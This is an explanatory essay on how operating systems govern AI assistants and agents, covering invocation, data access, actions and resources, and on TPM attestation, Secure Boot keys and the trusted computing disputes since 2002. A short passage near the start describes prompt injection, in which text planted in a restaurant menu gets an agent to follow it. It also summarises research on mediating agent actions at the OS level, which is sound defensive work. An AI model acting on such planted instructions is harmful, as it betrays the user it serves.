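# Operating-System Control of AI Use: Who Holds the Keys

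## How an operating system can control AI use, and which keys matter

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Linux, Android or iOS, is the software that runs a device's hardware and lets other programs share it. To read the disk, switch on the microphone or access another program, a program on a modern device normally has to send a request to the operating system, which carries it out or refuses it. This applies to AI programs too. An AI assistant, which answers questions or carries out tasks when a user asks, depends on the operating system for the button that opens it and the messages it summarises. An AI agent, which takes actions in files, apps or websites with little step-by-step direction, depends on the operating system for nearly everything it does.

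An operating system controls AI by enforcing rules about which AI can run on a device, what it can read and what it can do. Some of these rules protect the user, for instance by stopping an assistant from reading private messages without permission. Others favour the company behind the operating system, which often has its own assistant to promote, and some carry out government orders. A single rule can do more than one of these things, so its stated purpose is weak evidence of whose interests it serves.

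In debates about such rules, "holding the keys" can literally mean having the cryptographic secrets used to sign software, unlock data or vouch for a device. It can also mean having the power to set and change the rules. The same party does not always have both.

### Four points of control

In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to open parts of Android to competing assistants. The Commission's public explanation of that order, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, sorts the functions at stake into invocation (how the user summons the AI), context (what the AI can see), actions (what it can do) and resources (which of the device's computing resources it gets). The Commission drew up this list for a competition case, but it fits any operating system.

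Ordering dinner involves all of them. Suppose someone calls across the kitchen to their phone and asks its assistant to order the usual from the Thai restaurant.

For a phone to respond to a wake word while its screen is dark, something must already be listening. The operating system determines which companies' wake words get a response and what happens when someone presses and holds the home button. An assistant without this access still works, but someone who is cooking would have to wash both hands, unlock the phone and find the app. Most people in that position will use whichever assistant answers, so an operating-system vendor can put a rival at a serious disadvantage without banning it.

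Once summoned, the assistant has to work out what "the usual" means. The delivery app's past orders show this, but the address may be stored elsewhere. Operating systems generally keep each app's data separate from other apps, then provide controlled forms of access: a shared index of data that apps have agreed to release, a view of the screen, a reading from the location sensor. When a vendor refuses an assistant this access, outsiders can't easily tell why. Access that reveals last month's green curry could also reveal a message from the cook's doctor, so the vendor may be protecting privacy, but it may also be protecting its own assistant. Whether the vendor's assistant has to meet the same conditions is useful evidence.

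Then the assistant has to place the order. It can call a function that the delivery app has published for this purpose, similar to "send a message" or "schedule a meeting". Or it can open the app in a separate window and work through the screens as a person would. The second method does not need the cooperation of the app's developer, and it gives the assistant much broader power.

Broad power matters because of prompt injection, in which an AI reads text planted in content, which could be a restaurant's menu, and follows it as if it were the user's instruction. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's language model should be treated the way classic operating-system security treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose every action passes through a mediator. Many agents come with written instructions telling the model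 to behave safely. The paper points out that the model itself interprets those instructions, so text that arrives later can displace them. An operating-system rule that confines the assistant to the delivery app applies regardless of what the model has read.

The researchers studied four widely used open-source agents. All four fed trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, and ran the code that enforced limits on file access with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming material. These agents run in the user's own environment and accept third-party extensions, so the results do not apply directly to the more closely managed assistants that phone makers ship, though the general lesson about where to put the enforcement still does. The researchers also concluded that standard operating-system techniques would mitigate many of the weaknesses, but that some agent capabilities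 stay insecure by design.

The dinner order also uses computing resources. Turning speech into text may use an on-device model, an AI model that runs on the user's own hardware, which takes memory and processor time. The assistant must also keep running after the screen goes dark, because the order never reaches the restaurant if the operating system suspends the assistant halfway through. Vendors also choose which model comes preinstalled, and that choice can bring a rule about what an assistant may say into the system software.

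According to the European Commission's announcement of the order, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google's own assistant had full access to such functions, while competitors' assistants had only restricted access. The detailed list of Android features is part of the later dispute between the EU and the phone companies.

### Keys that sign, unlock and vouch

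An operating system can enforce a rule only if nobody has replaced the operating system. Cryptographic keys guard against that, and many of them come in pairs. The owner of a pair keeps the private half secret and gives out the public half. Anyone can use the public half to check signatures made with the private half, but not to make them.

A software maker signs a program by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signing that fingerprint with a private key. The device stores the public keys of the signers it accepts and uses them to check signatures. Secure Boot applies this check at start-up, so that a computer starts only software signed by a key accepted by its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* describes the process as authenticating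 each module before it may run. The firmware also keeps a deny list of certificates and fingerprints of software that has lost its approval, according to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025).

A valid signature shows who approved the software and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the software treats its user well. Whoever holds the signer's private key shares control over what the device accepts with whoever maintains its list of accepted signers. On a PC, that list is in the firmware, and the maker, Microsoft and sometimes the owner each have some control over it.

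Keys that unlock data work more simply, because whoever has the key can read the data. With disk encryption, the common case, the user usually wants the lock, but an AI model can be locked against the user. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a manufacturer that wants to protect an AI model installed on devices it has sold. The manufacturer stores the model on the device in encrypted form and releases the key only after the device has proved that it is in an acceptable state. The document lists the customer as a possible attacker. A person can therefore own a device and run a model on it without being able to inspect the model. An open-weight model has no such key to withhold, because anyone can download and run its parameters.

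Other keys are used to authenticate the device itself. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip or firmware component that stores keys and records which software a computer started. The chip maker gives each TPM a unique endorsement key that identifies it. Because this key stays the same for the life of the chip, a service that saw it could track the machine. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes how Windows avoids this. The TPM creates a substitute, called an attestation identity key, and a Microsoft cloud service certifies it after confirming that it is in a genuine TPM. The device then signs its reports with this new key, whose private half never leaves the chip.

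The owner cannot extract the key either. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's user or owner must be unable to modify or extract these keys, since anyone who could would be able to forge a report. This will reassure a bank or an employer, but an owner may wonder who controls the machine, and that worry drove much of the argument over trusted computing from 2002 onward.

### What a TPM records

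*Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that the TPM is needed because software cannot reliably check itself. Malware that gains the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch the antivirus off and hide. A trustworthy record of what a computer has started therefore has to be stored where ordinary software cannot rewrite it. The industry group behind the TPM wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so its designers made it a passive part that only responds to commands.

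The record lives in special registers inside the TPM. Each register holds one hash value, and the firmware's measurements start from zero when the machine powers on. No command writes a chosen value into a register directly. Software can only extend it, and the TPM then performs this calculation:

*new value = hash(old value + hash(component))*

The plus sign means joining two values end to end, not adding them. Measured boot extends the register with a fingerprint of each piece of software at start-up, without blocking any of it. A small piece of protected code fingerprints the firmware and extends the register before the firmware runs. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, which loads the operating system, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel, the operating system's core.

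In a toy version, the hash is the remainder after dividing by 97, and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the fingerprints 12, 35 and 60. On a second machine, somebody has altered the bootloader, so its fingerprint is 36.

| Start-up step | Original machine | Machine with altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 00 and 12 give 0012; remainder **12** | 00 and 12 give 0012; remainder **12** |
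| Bootloader | 12 and 35 give 1235; remainder **71** | 12 and 36 give 1236; remainder **72** |
| Kernel | 71 and 60 give 7160; remainder **79** | 72 and 60 give 7260; remainder **82** |

Both machines loaded the same kernel, but their registers end with different values because each value depends on the one before it. The altered bootloader cannot remove its own fingerprint, because the fingerprint entered the register before the bootloader ran and the bootloader can only extend the register.

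With remainders, it is easy to find an extra component that brings 82 back to 79. A real hash function makes that search infeasible, though hash functions can weaken over time. TPM 1.2 relied on SHA-1, which was designed so that finding two messages with the same fingerprint would take about 2^80 attempts; Osborn and Challener put the figure at about 2^61.5 by 2013. TPM 2.0 allows stronger functions. Real TPMs also spread the measurements over several registers.

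Nothing measures the first piece of code, so everyone who relies on the record has to take that code on trust from the manufacturer. A final value such as 79 means little by itself, so the computer also keeps a log of every component it measured. To check the log, someone repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares the result with the register's value. If anyone has edited the log, the two will not match.

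The TPM can also seal a key, which means tying it to the values in the registers. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key, as the NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes. Only the original chip can release the key, and only when the start-up measurements match the expected ones. A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't get the key, and neither can malware that has replaced the bootloader.

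### One attestation, from random number to decision

Sealing uses the record inside the machine, whereas remote attestation uses it to give another party signed proof of what software the machine is running. The party that receives the result and uses it to decide what to allow is called the relying party. For example, if a company server uses attestation to decide whether an employee's laptop may join the company network, the server is the relying party.

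1. The server sends the laptop a random number that it has not used before.
2. Software on the laptop passes the number to the TPM and asks for a report on the registers.
3. The TPM hashes the register values together with the random number and signs the result with its identity key. Engineers call this signed result a quote.
4. The laptop returns the quote, the start-up log and the certificate for the identity key.
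5. A verifier checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate, that the signature is valid, that the random number is the one the server sent, and that the log reproduces the register values. It then compares the entries in the log with values it considers good.
6. The server, as relying party, reads the verdict and grants or denies access.

The random number prevents a compromised laptop from replaying a quote that it saved on an earlier day, when its software was in order. With it, the server knows that the TPM signed the reply after the request went out, but not whether the software has changed since. Start-up measurements also cover only start-up, so they will not include an AI app launched an hour later unless the operating system goes on measuring. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this extension, in which the kernel measures an application and adds the measurement to the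 evidence. A relying party could then learn which application is running, as well as which operating system.

The verifier and the relying party may be the same machine, but different companies often run them. On Windows, a Microsoft cloud service can check the quote and log and turn them into plain statements, for example that disk encryption is on. The employer's management server then applies the employer's rules to those statements. Two parties therefore write policy, one on how to interpret the evidence and the other on how to act on it, and neither has to be the person using the laptop. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways an attempt can fail when the device collects the verdict itself: the verifier rejects the evidence, the relying party rejects the verdict, or the device can't reach the verifier. If the device can't reach the verifier, it can be locked out even when it is sound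 and its report is accurate.

Attestation can also reduce privacy, since the evidence can reveal a good deal about a device and its user. Some schemes reduce this exposure by letting a device prove that it belongs to a large group of acceptable devices without identifying itself. A server can also use attestation to prove itself to the user's device.

### When a report becomes a refusal

Secure Boot stops software from starting if its signature is missing or it is on the deny list. Measured boot records the fingerprint of whatever starts, approved or not, but doesn't block anything. The NSA calls the TPM "an observer by design", meaning that another component has to check its data and act on them. In Windows, too, a failed measurement does not stop the machine from starting. Health attestation, Microsoft's name for this kind of report, is off until a security or device-management product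 enables it.

The line blurs once someone attaches a consequence to the report. Microsoft recommends this in its guidance, arguing that a complete security system must impose a consequence on unhealthy devices, such as refusing them access to valuable resources. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state.

If a PC owner turns off Secure Boot to run a version of Linux she compiled herself, the PC allows it and starts normally. Its TPM records that Secure Boot is off, along with the kernel's fingerprint. When she connects to a service that requires attestation, the PC reports both facts accurately, and the service rejects her because they fall outside its policy. She can still run her software, but she can't use it for banking, work or anything else that uses the same kind of check. She can go elsewhere if only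 one service does this, but if most do, her freedom to choose her own software has little practical value.

Her kernel may be as secure as the standard one. A verifier recognises good software by comparing its fingerprint with a list that somebody has to supply. The NSA found in 2024 that few vendors published such values, whereas the equivalent data for Secure Boot were widely available. A fingerprint that appears on no list may belong to malware or to a careful hobbyist's software, and the verifier cannot tell which from the fingerprint alone.

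There is still a serious case for the refusal. Some of the most dangerous malware loads before the antivirus program and makes the machine report that it is safe. A bank that accepted every machine's report without proof would put its customers at risk, including this one. Employers have a simpler argument, since they often own the laptops. The disagreement is mostly about which services may demand a report, how narrow their lists of accepted software may be, and whether people who run something unusual have any way to show that it is safe.

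### Four questions about any control

Knowing how a control works is not enough to tell whom it serves. The same TPM can protect a diary from a thief or block a customer from using a model she has paid for. Four questions help distinguish such cases.

The company whose name is on a device often doesn't write the rules for it. A phone maker may write the permission screen, a government may dictate what that screen must contain, and a bank may set a condition that in practice determines which operating system its customers use.

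An owner override is a device owner's ability to set aside a control or to choose what the device reports about itself. An owner may have one ability without the other. In the Linux example, she could set Secure Boot aside but could not make the TPM report that she hadn't. The owner and the user may also be different people, as with a company laptop or a child's phone, and an override for one restricts the other.

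A vendor may promise that an assistant reads the screen only with consent, or that rival assistants receive equal treatment. Testing these promises may require source code, published fingerprints or legal powers of inspection, which ordinary users rarely have.

It matters who can change or revoke a permission later, because these rules arrive by update, long after the purchase. A new entry on a deny list can block software that ran the day before, and a vendor can withdraw a permission that a competitor's product depends on. Regulators have begun to write rules about such changes. The European Commission requires that when Google adds a new capability to the Android functions covered by the Commission's order, competing services get it at the same time as Google's own.

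## The dispute over trusted computing from 2002

In the early 2000s, an ordinary PC could not protect data from the software running on it. A virus could read the user's files and record keystrokes. Two industry projects proposed to fix this with new hardware, an approach known as trusted computing.

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, whose members included Intel, IBM, HP and Microsoft, designed the chip now known as the TPM. The alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the specifications in 2003. Microsoft announced a more ambitious project of its own in the summer of 2002 under the code name Palladium, and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base the following January. In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published, the project's general manager, John Manferdelli, said it had begun about four years earlier among employees who were trying to protect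 online movies from copying and then saw wider uses for their design.

### What Palladium would have added to a PC

A technical FAQ from Microsoft (2003) describes a computer on which Windows and its programs would run as before, alongside a small separate kernel called the nexus. A program with something to protect would put its sensitive part into an agent under the nexus. The processor would stop all other software, including Windows, from reading or changing the agent's memory. The agent would receive keystrokes in encrypted form and have a protected region of the screen.

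The agent also needed somewhere to keep its data when the PC was off. A TPM can seal a key to a computer's start-up measurements, as BitLocker does. Palladium would have gone further and sealed data to an individual program. Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, gives the example of a diary program that encrypts each entry with a key that depends partly on the program's fingerprint and partly on the machine. The program doesn't need to store the key on the disk, because the hardware can produce it again whenever the same program requests it on the same machine. If the SirCam worm, which had recently been mailing people's files to strangers, had mailed a sealed diary, the strangers could not have read it. An altered copy of the diary program could not open the file either, because its fingerprint would be different.

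But a rival company's diary program also has a different fingerprint, so if the owner switches, the new program can't open the old entries unless the first program allows it. Microsoft's FAQ says a program could restrict its data to itself or to other components it trusted, so in practice whoever wrote the program makes the choice.

The last feature, remote attestation, let an agent prove to another computer which nexus and software had produced a message.

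### The case for the defence

Microsoft's best argument was that people could not safely do important things on the computers they had. In an interview from Microsoft (2003), Bryan Willman, one of its engineers, gave the example of a patient who wants to discuss a condition with a doctor and a pharmacist. The patient's home PC is full of software that the family has installed, some of which may be malicious. With Palladium, the conversation could take place in the protected environment, whatever else was happening on the machine.

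Microsoft also denied that it was taking control of the PC. It said the nexus played no part in starting the operating system or loading ordinary programs, so it could not block them. Anyone could write a protected program without Microsoft's approval, and the user would decide which ones ran. No protected program could censor, monitor or disable another without the user's permission. Microsoft also promised to publish the source code of the trusted components so that outsiders could check them.

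Digital rights management (DRM) is software that enforces the conditions a publisher attaches to a film, song or document. Microsoft argued that this copy-protection mechanism would serve everyone, because if it could enforce a studio's rules for a film on a customer's PC, it could also enforce a patient's rules for their records on someone else's. CRN's *Gates Unveils Next Generation Secure Computing Base* reported a 2003 speech in which Bill Gates promised both "privacy guarantees" and "document distribution controls".

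The FAQ said that the design would impose no policy the user had not approved. It also defined DRM as enforcing a policy the user had accepted, even if the machine's owner later tried to get round it. These statements are compatible only because the user gives approval once. A customer who accepts a film's conditions can't later withdraw that agreement and keep the film.

In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM*, David Safford (2002) of IBM Research defended the chip but not Palladium. He called DRM "stupid" and wrote that it took away consumers' existing rights, but argued that condemning the chip for it made no more sense than banning encryption because terrorists use it. His technical evidence was good. The chip had little protection against someone with physical access to it, which would be odd if it were meant to guard films from the PC's owner. Its purpose was to protect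 the owner's keys and files from outside software. IBM let owners disable the chip, and they could even unplug it.

### Lock-in, remote censorship and deals that change

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* on 26 June 2002 and kept revising it. An early version described the chip as taking charge of start-up and checking each component. Safford showed that this was wrong, since the chip only answers requests. Anderson's *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) corrected the error by describing the chip as a passive monitor. It still described the nexus as checking hardware against an approved list, a function that appears nowhere in Microsoft's FAQ.

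Anderson argued that trusted computing would make it harder for customers to leave a software vendor. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office had to install a rival product, train its staff and convert its files. If the firm had also received protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients, it would need a signed permission from every client to move them to new software. Anderson expected the firm to stay, which would let Microsoft raise its prices. If leaving costs a customer $500, the vendor can charge about $500 more than a rival before the customer gains by switching. Anderson drew on a result from the economics of software, that a software company is worth roughly the total cost its customers would bear in switching. In Europe, competitors had a legal right to try to work out each other's file formats, but he pointed out that they would fail without the keys.

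Anderson also worried about censorship. A protected program would take its rules from a server controlled by the program's author, so a court could order the author to make every copy delete a given document. Anderson expected this to begin with a police order against child abuse images, spread to libel and copyright cases, and end with dictators erasing everything a dissident had written. Microsoft replied that the nexus had no mechanism for deleting or filtering content. That was true, but Anderson had described deletion by the application, not the nexus. Schoen, who was careful to correct exaggerations, agreed that if a program's author built in a list of banned documents, the computer's owner would find the list essentially impossible to override.

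Anderson agreed that people could switch the system off, but said they would then lose the keys to their files and bank accounts. He thought the consequences might be "simply intolerable" by 2008.

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, first written in 2002, Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, asked who a computer should take its orders from and renamed the technology "treacherous computing". He warned that even if customers studied a program's restrictions and accepted them, the program could download new ones after they had come to depend on it. Someone who decrypts a message with the encryption program GPG gets an ordinary document that they can read, copy or forward, whereas a protected program could display the same message but block copying and forwarding. Stallman also feared that free operating systems might become impossible to install. He conceded that the benefits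 supporters described were often real, but thought them unimportant compared with the loss of control.

### Owner override

Schoen accepted much more of Microsoft's account. He thought that isolation, sealed storage and protected input were useful, that the design did not prevent anyone from running any program, and that the hardware was not tied to Windows. He objected to attestation because it treated the owner as one more attacker.

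Before trusted computing, nobody at the other end of a connection could reliably tell what software a PC was running. Some banks said they required Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set theirs to identify itself as Microsoft's. Samba, a free program, could stand in for a Windows file server because Windows machines could not detect the difference. Schoen thought this uncertainty protected consumers. If attestation became routine, the bank would get either an accurate report of the customer's software or a refusal, and a refusal would look suspicious.

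Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles*, argues that attestation can put less common platforms at a disadvantage even if no one intends it. A service that checks software has to pay to study each version it accepts, and proving a new platform equivalent to an old one might cost millions of dollars, so the service will naturally begin with the most common platforms. The others then work with fewer services and lose users, which gives the next service even less reason to study them. Before attestation, the developers of a minority platform could make it compatible themselves, as Samba's did, but with attestation they would need the cooperation of people with little reason to help.

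The Trusted Computing Group had anticipated part of this. In the draft principles that Schoen was answering, it acknowledged that the technology might "significantly alter the balance of power" between the owners of data and the owners of computers. It condemned coercing people into using the TPM, but allowed such coercion where it was "completely appropriate". Schoen replied that most companies regard their own decisions as appropriate.

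Schoen's remedy was owner override, which he had been working on since at least 2002. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) published an outline, and Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* explains how the chip would do it. An owner who was physically present could order the TPM to sign a report as if its registers held values the owner chose. In the toy example of measured boot, a PC with standard software ended with the value 79, and one with an altered bootloader ended with 82. If a service accepted only 79, the owner of the altered PC could have the TPM report 79.

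| What has happened to the PC | Value reported without override | Value reported with override available |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 79 |
| A virus has altered the bootloader | 82 | 82 |
| The owner has altered the bootloader | 82, or no report | 79 if the owner orders it, otherwise 82 |
| An employee has altered the bootloader on a company laptop | 82 | 82, since the employer holds the owner's credentials |

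Schoen thought that the security benefits would survive because a virus can't prove at the keyboard that it is the owner, so the service would still detect it (second row). Under the proposal, the owner could again use a different browser or operating system without the bank's permission (third row).

It would also make DRM built on attestation fail, because a film company could no longer be sure that its film was going to a player that enforced its rules. A company that wanted to refuse its rivals' programs would lose its means of identifying them. Schoen listed some less objectionable uses of attestation that would also be lost. Game companies couldn't use it to stop cheating, projects that borrow strangers' computers for scientific calculations couldn't verify the results with it, and services couldn't enforce rules that protect users from their own mistakes.

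### Whether an alterable report is worth anything

The obvious objection to letting the subject of an attestation report rewrite it is that nobody would then rely on the report. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a post on the blog Unlimited Freedom, compared the idea to fixing cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and suggested that dropping attestation altogether would be simpler.

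Owner override makes attestation useless against owners, as intended, but leaves it useful against intruders. A bank worried about criminals infecting its customers' PCs can still use the attestation report, because the customer has no reason to hide the infection and the criminal can't operate the override from another country. A game company that distrusts its players can't rely on the report, because the players control the override.

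The proposal has a more serious problem when the owner is the stronger party. In his interview, Willman imagined a shop that receives a customer's address, prints a label and deletes the address, with attestation assuring the customer that it would do so. Because the shop owns its server, an override would let it report the software that deletes addresses while running something else. Schoen acknowledged that his proposal would disappoint developers who wanted to trust a remote computer without trusting its owner. It would also disappoint customers, for whom this is one of the best uses of the technology. Limiting the override to personal devices would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to decide which devices counted as personal.

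Unlimited Freedom also argued that Schoen had blamed the wrong feature, since sealed storage was what would trap people's files. Whether overriding the PC's report would help depends on where the file came from. A server uses the report to determine whether to send a film, so an owner who controls the report can have the film sent to a less restrictive player. But if a word processor creates a document on the PC and seals it there, no report is involved, and changing reports does nothing. The law firm in Anderson's example would have both kinds of file.

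*Owner Override* (Bechtold 2003), a legal scholar's commentary on the proposal, pointed out the same gap and suggested another approach. Services would always receive true reports, but the law would let them refuse a customer only for security reasons. AOL, for example, could not block Yahoo's messaging program if that program was just as safe. Bechtold admitted that companies would present commercial motives as security concerns, a danger the court in the US antitrust case against Microsoft had already noted. He did not claim to know which approach was better, but he predicted that lawyers would prefer his and technologists would prefer Schoen's. An override works without anyone having to prove a motive, but a legal rule could preserve the true report from Willman's shop.

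The companies resisted the override, according to Schoen, and TPMs still don't have one.

### What became of Palladium

Palladium itself failed for more ordinary reasons. Software makers would have had to rewrite their programs with protected agents to benefit from it, and they and their business customers objected. Evers (2004) reported in *WinHEC* that by May 2004 Microsoft was reworking the design so that some of the benefits would come without new code. At the WinHEC conference that month, the company denied that it had cancelled the project, which a product manager told eWeek was "alive and kicking" (*Microsoft*, 2004).

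A year later Microsoft postponed most of the project. It kept support for TPMs and a feature called Secure Startup (later BitLocker), which a Microsoft manager described to IT World Canada as the "first manifestation" of the larger plan. Schoen attended the 2005 conference and found that the next version of Windows, later named Vista, would use the TPM for disk encryption but would not support remote attestation (Schoen 2005). He did not object to the encryption, since authorised users could still back up their data and move it elsewhere, but he warned that the same chip could later support a return to the original plan.

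### The predictions and what happened

When Anderson's deadline arrived in 2008, a home user could leave the TPM off and lose little besides some convenience in encrypting a disk. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM a "total failure" as a way of checking that PCs obeyed copy restrictions, and noted that media companies were using other methods. He concluded there was no immediate reason to avoid a PC that contained one.

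Unlimited Freedom, which disputed the critics' arguments, correctly predicted in 2003 that attestation would be among the last parts to arrive, because it needed a worldwide system for certifying keys that no one had built. Safford had said that IBM kept no record of its chips' endorsement keys, since no customer had asked. PCs also come in so many combinations of hardware and software that deciding which ones to accept would have been expensive, as Schoen had argued. On a phone, a single company often controls both the hardware and the software, which probably explains why attestation took hold there first.

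Schoen's prediction about banks came true on phones almost as he stated it. Apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is running an approved version of Android, and Stallman's 2022 postscript reports that some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version. The service does not use a TPM, and the owner has no override. The exclusion of GrapheneOS also supports Schoen's argument about minority platforms.

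In 2021 Riot Games began requiring a TPM and Secure Boot to play its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11, as part of its effort against cheating. Schoen and Anderson had both said trusted computing could reduce cheating, and most players would probably accept the requirement in exchange for less of it.

Anderson's fear about Word documents did not come true. Microsoft published its Office formats as a standard, and competing programs can still open them. Remote deletion did happen, but it did not require a TPM. In 2009 Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers after discovering that the seller had no right to the book. Amazon could do this because it controlled the device's software. This supports Anderson's general point about power but suggests that he focused on the wrong component.

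Stallman feared that free operating systems would become impossible to install. That has happened on many phones, cars and televisions, but PCs can still run Linux. *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012), an essay by Cory Doctorow, shows that the chip doesn't determine who controls the device. In one design, the device accepts only software signed by parties the manufacturer chose. In the other, the owner chooses the signers, and the chip confirms that nobody has substituted other software.

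Windows 11, released in 2021, required a TPM on nearly every new Windows PC. Stallman wrote a year later that the threat he had described in 2002 was now "terrifyingly real", because the newer TPM could support both attestation and DRM. But the harm he cited came from phones, and for most Windows users the chip's main visible use is still disk encryption.

Microsoft's forecasts were not much more accurate. Manferdelli said in 2002 that Palladium would greatly reduce the risk of many viruses, but a year later the company's FAQ answered "No" to the question of whether the system would prevent them. Its engineers were right that the hardware would gradually become standard in homes, although this took about eighteen years. Microsoft never had to keep its promise to publish the source code, because it never shipped the nexus.

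## Secure Boot and disk recovery keys on PCs

Stallman's fear that PCs would stop accepting free operating systems was closest to coming true in 2011, because of Secure Boot rather than the TPM. Secure Boot is a start-up check, and an operating system's rules about AI also depend on it.

### The keys in PC firmware

Secure Boot relies on four sets of entries in the firmware, arranged so that some control changes to others.

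| Entry | Who usually controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The PC maker | Authorises changes to the key exchange keys |
| Key exchange keys | Microsoft, often alongside the PC maker | Authorise changes to the two lists below |
| Allowed list | Whoever holds a key exchange key | Names the certificates and fingerprints of software that may start |
| Revoked list | Whoever holds a key exchange key | Names software that may not start, even if the allowed list would accept it |

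Nearly every PC sold with Windows contains a key exchange key from Microsoft. This lets Microsoft block a dangerous bootloader on all of them through Windows Update, without asking each manufacturer. But Microsoft can't replace the key itself this way, because that change must be signed with the PC maker's platform key.

On most PCs, an owner at the keyboard can replace these entries in the firmware menu and install their own platform key. Few people do this, partly because some graphics cards and other components contain start-up code that Microsoft signed, and a PC without Microsoft's keys may not run it.

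The security of a platform key depends on the company that looks after it. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of PC and server models had shipped with a sample platform key that the firmware supplier had labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of that key had leaked. Customers had no practical way of noticing, because Secure Boot appeared to be on and working.

### The Windows 8 dispute

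Microsoft planned to require PC makers that wanted the Windows 8 logo to ship their machines with Secure Boot on. In September 2011 Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer at Red Hat, pointed out that such a machine would not start an ordinary copy of Linux if its firmware contained only the keys of Microsoft and the PC maker.

Microsoft replied that "the customer is in control of their PC" and that manufacturers were free to include a switch to turn off Secure Boot. Garrett answered that this was accurate but beside the point, because manufacturers were not required to include the switch or to accept anyone else's keys. A manufacturer under cost pressure might leave both out without being hostile to Linux.

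The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, argued that the feature should be called Secure Boot only if owners could decide what to trust, and "Restricted Boot" otherwise. Tens of thousands of people signed its statement asking manufacturers to let owners turn the check off or install a free system. The Linux Foundation, an industry body, asked for PCs to ship without a platform key so that the first owner could install one. This would have given owners the most control, but buyers who never opened the firmware menu would have had no protection until an operating system set it up for them.

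For ordinary PCs, the certification rules that Microsoft published in December 2011 met the main demand. On machines with Intel-type processors, manufacturers had to let a physically present user turn Secure Boot off or change the keys in a custom mode. On devices with ARM processors, the type used in phones and tablets, the rules prohibited both options.

Microsoft was a newcomer to tablets and had no dominant position there, which made a competition case against the ARM rule difficult. The rule still shows what Microsoft chose when it expected less resistance. Microsoft also reserved the traditional desktop on those devices, which ran Windows RT, for its own programs. Mozilla complained in 2012 that this kept a full version of its Firefox browser off them. Windows RT sold badly and Microsoft abandoned it.

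Despite the concession on ordinary PCs, Hispalinux, a Spanish association of Linux users, complained to the European Commission in March 2013 that Secure Boot obstructed rival operating systems. The Commission had already said it saw no evidence of a breach of competition law, partly because manufacturers could let users disable Secure Boot.

### How Linux starts with Microsoft's signature

Turning off Secure Boot is a poor solution for someone who wants both Linux and the protection, and it requires every new Linux user to start by changing a security setting. Garrett described the alternatives in 2012, when Fedora, the free Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, had to choose one. Fedora could have asked every PC maker to include its key, but this would have favoured Fedora over smaller distributions and probably missed many manufacturers. A common signing authority for all Linux systems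 would have been expensive to run. The remaining option was to pay $99 for access to Microsoft's signing service.

Microsoft uses one certificate to sign Windows and another to sign other companies' start-up software. The second signs a small program called shim, which connects Microsoft's chain of trust to the distribution's own:

1. The firmware checks shim's signature against the allowed list, looks for it on the revoked list, and starts it.
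2. Shim contains the Linux distribution's public key. It uses this key to check the bootloader, usually a program called GRUB.
3. GRUB loads the Linux kernel, and shim's code checks the kernel's signature.
4. The kernel checks the drivers it loads.

With this arrangement, Microsoft doesn't have to approve every new kernel. It signs shim occasionally, after volunteers from several distributions have reviewed it, and each distribution signs everything else. Microsoft's rules exclude software under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, the license GRUB uses, so GRUB could not simply replace shim.

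That licence can require a company that sells a locked device to give customers the keys they need to run modified software. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu distribution, had earlier planned to drop GRUB on Secure Boot machines because it feared that a manufacturer's mistake could force it to reveal its private signing key. The Free Software Foundation replied that the duty would fall on the manufacturer, and Canonical changed its mind. The Foundation also regretted that people would have to trust Microsoft to start an official copy of Fedora.

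Shim also accepts keys that the owner adds, known as machine owner keys. The owner creates a key pair, asks Linux to register the public half and chooses a temporary password. At the next restart, before any operating system loads, the owner enters the password and confirms the change. As with Schoen's owner override, malware can't approve the change because approval requires someone at the keyboard.

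The woman who compiled her own kernel could therefore leave Secure Boot on and sign the kernel herself with a machine owner key. This would not help her with the bank, because the attestation report would still show an unfamiliar kernel.

### What later Windows versions require

In 2015, Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 10 stopped requiring manufacturers to include an off switch for Secure Boot. Its current rules let them omit both the switch and the custom key mode on systems they intend to lock down. Most PCs, including most recent Windows laptops with ARM processors, still have both because manufacturers choose to include them.

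Windows 11 requires a PC that supports Secure Boot, but Secure Boot does not have to be on. New certified PCs ship with it on. Some business laptops have more restrictive defaults. In 2022 Garrett found that a new Lenovo ThinkPad did not trust the certificate that signs shim, so it would not start Linux until the owner changed a firmware setting. Microsoft required this default on its "secured-core" PCs, a category with stricter protection.

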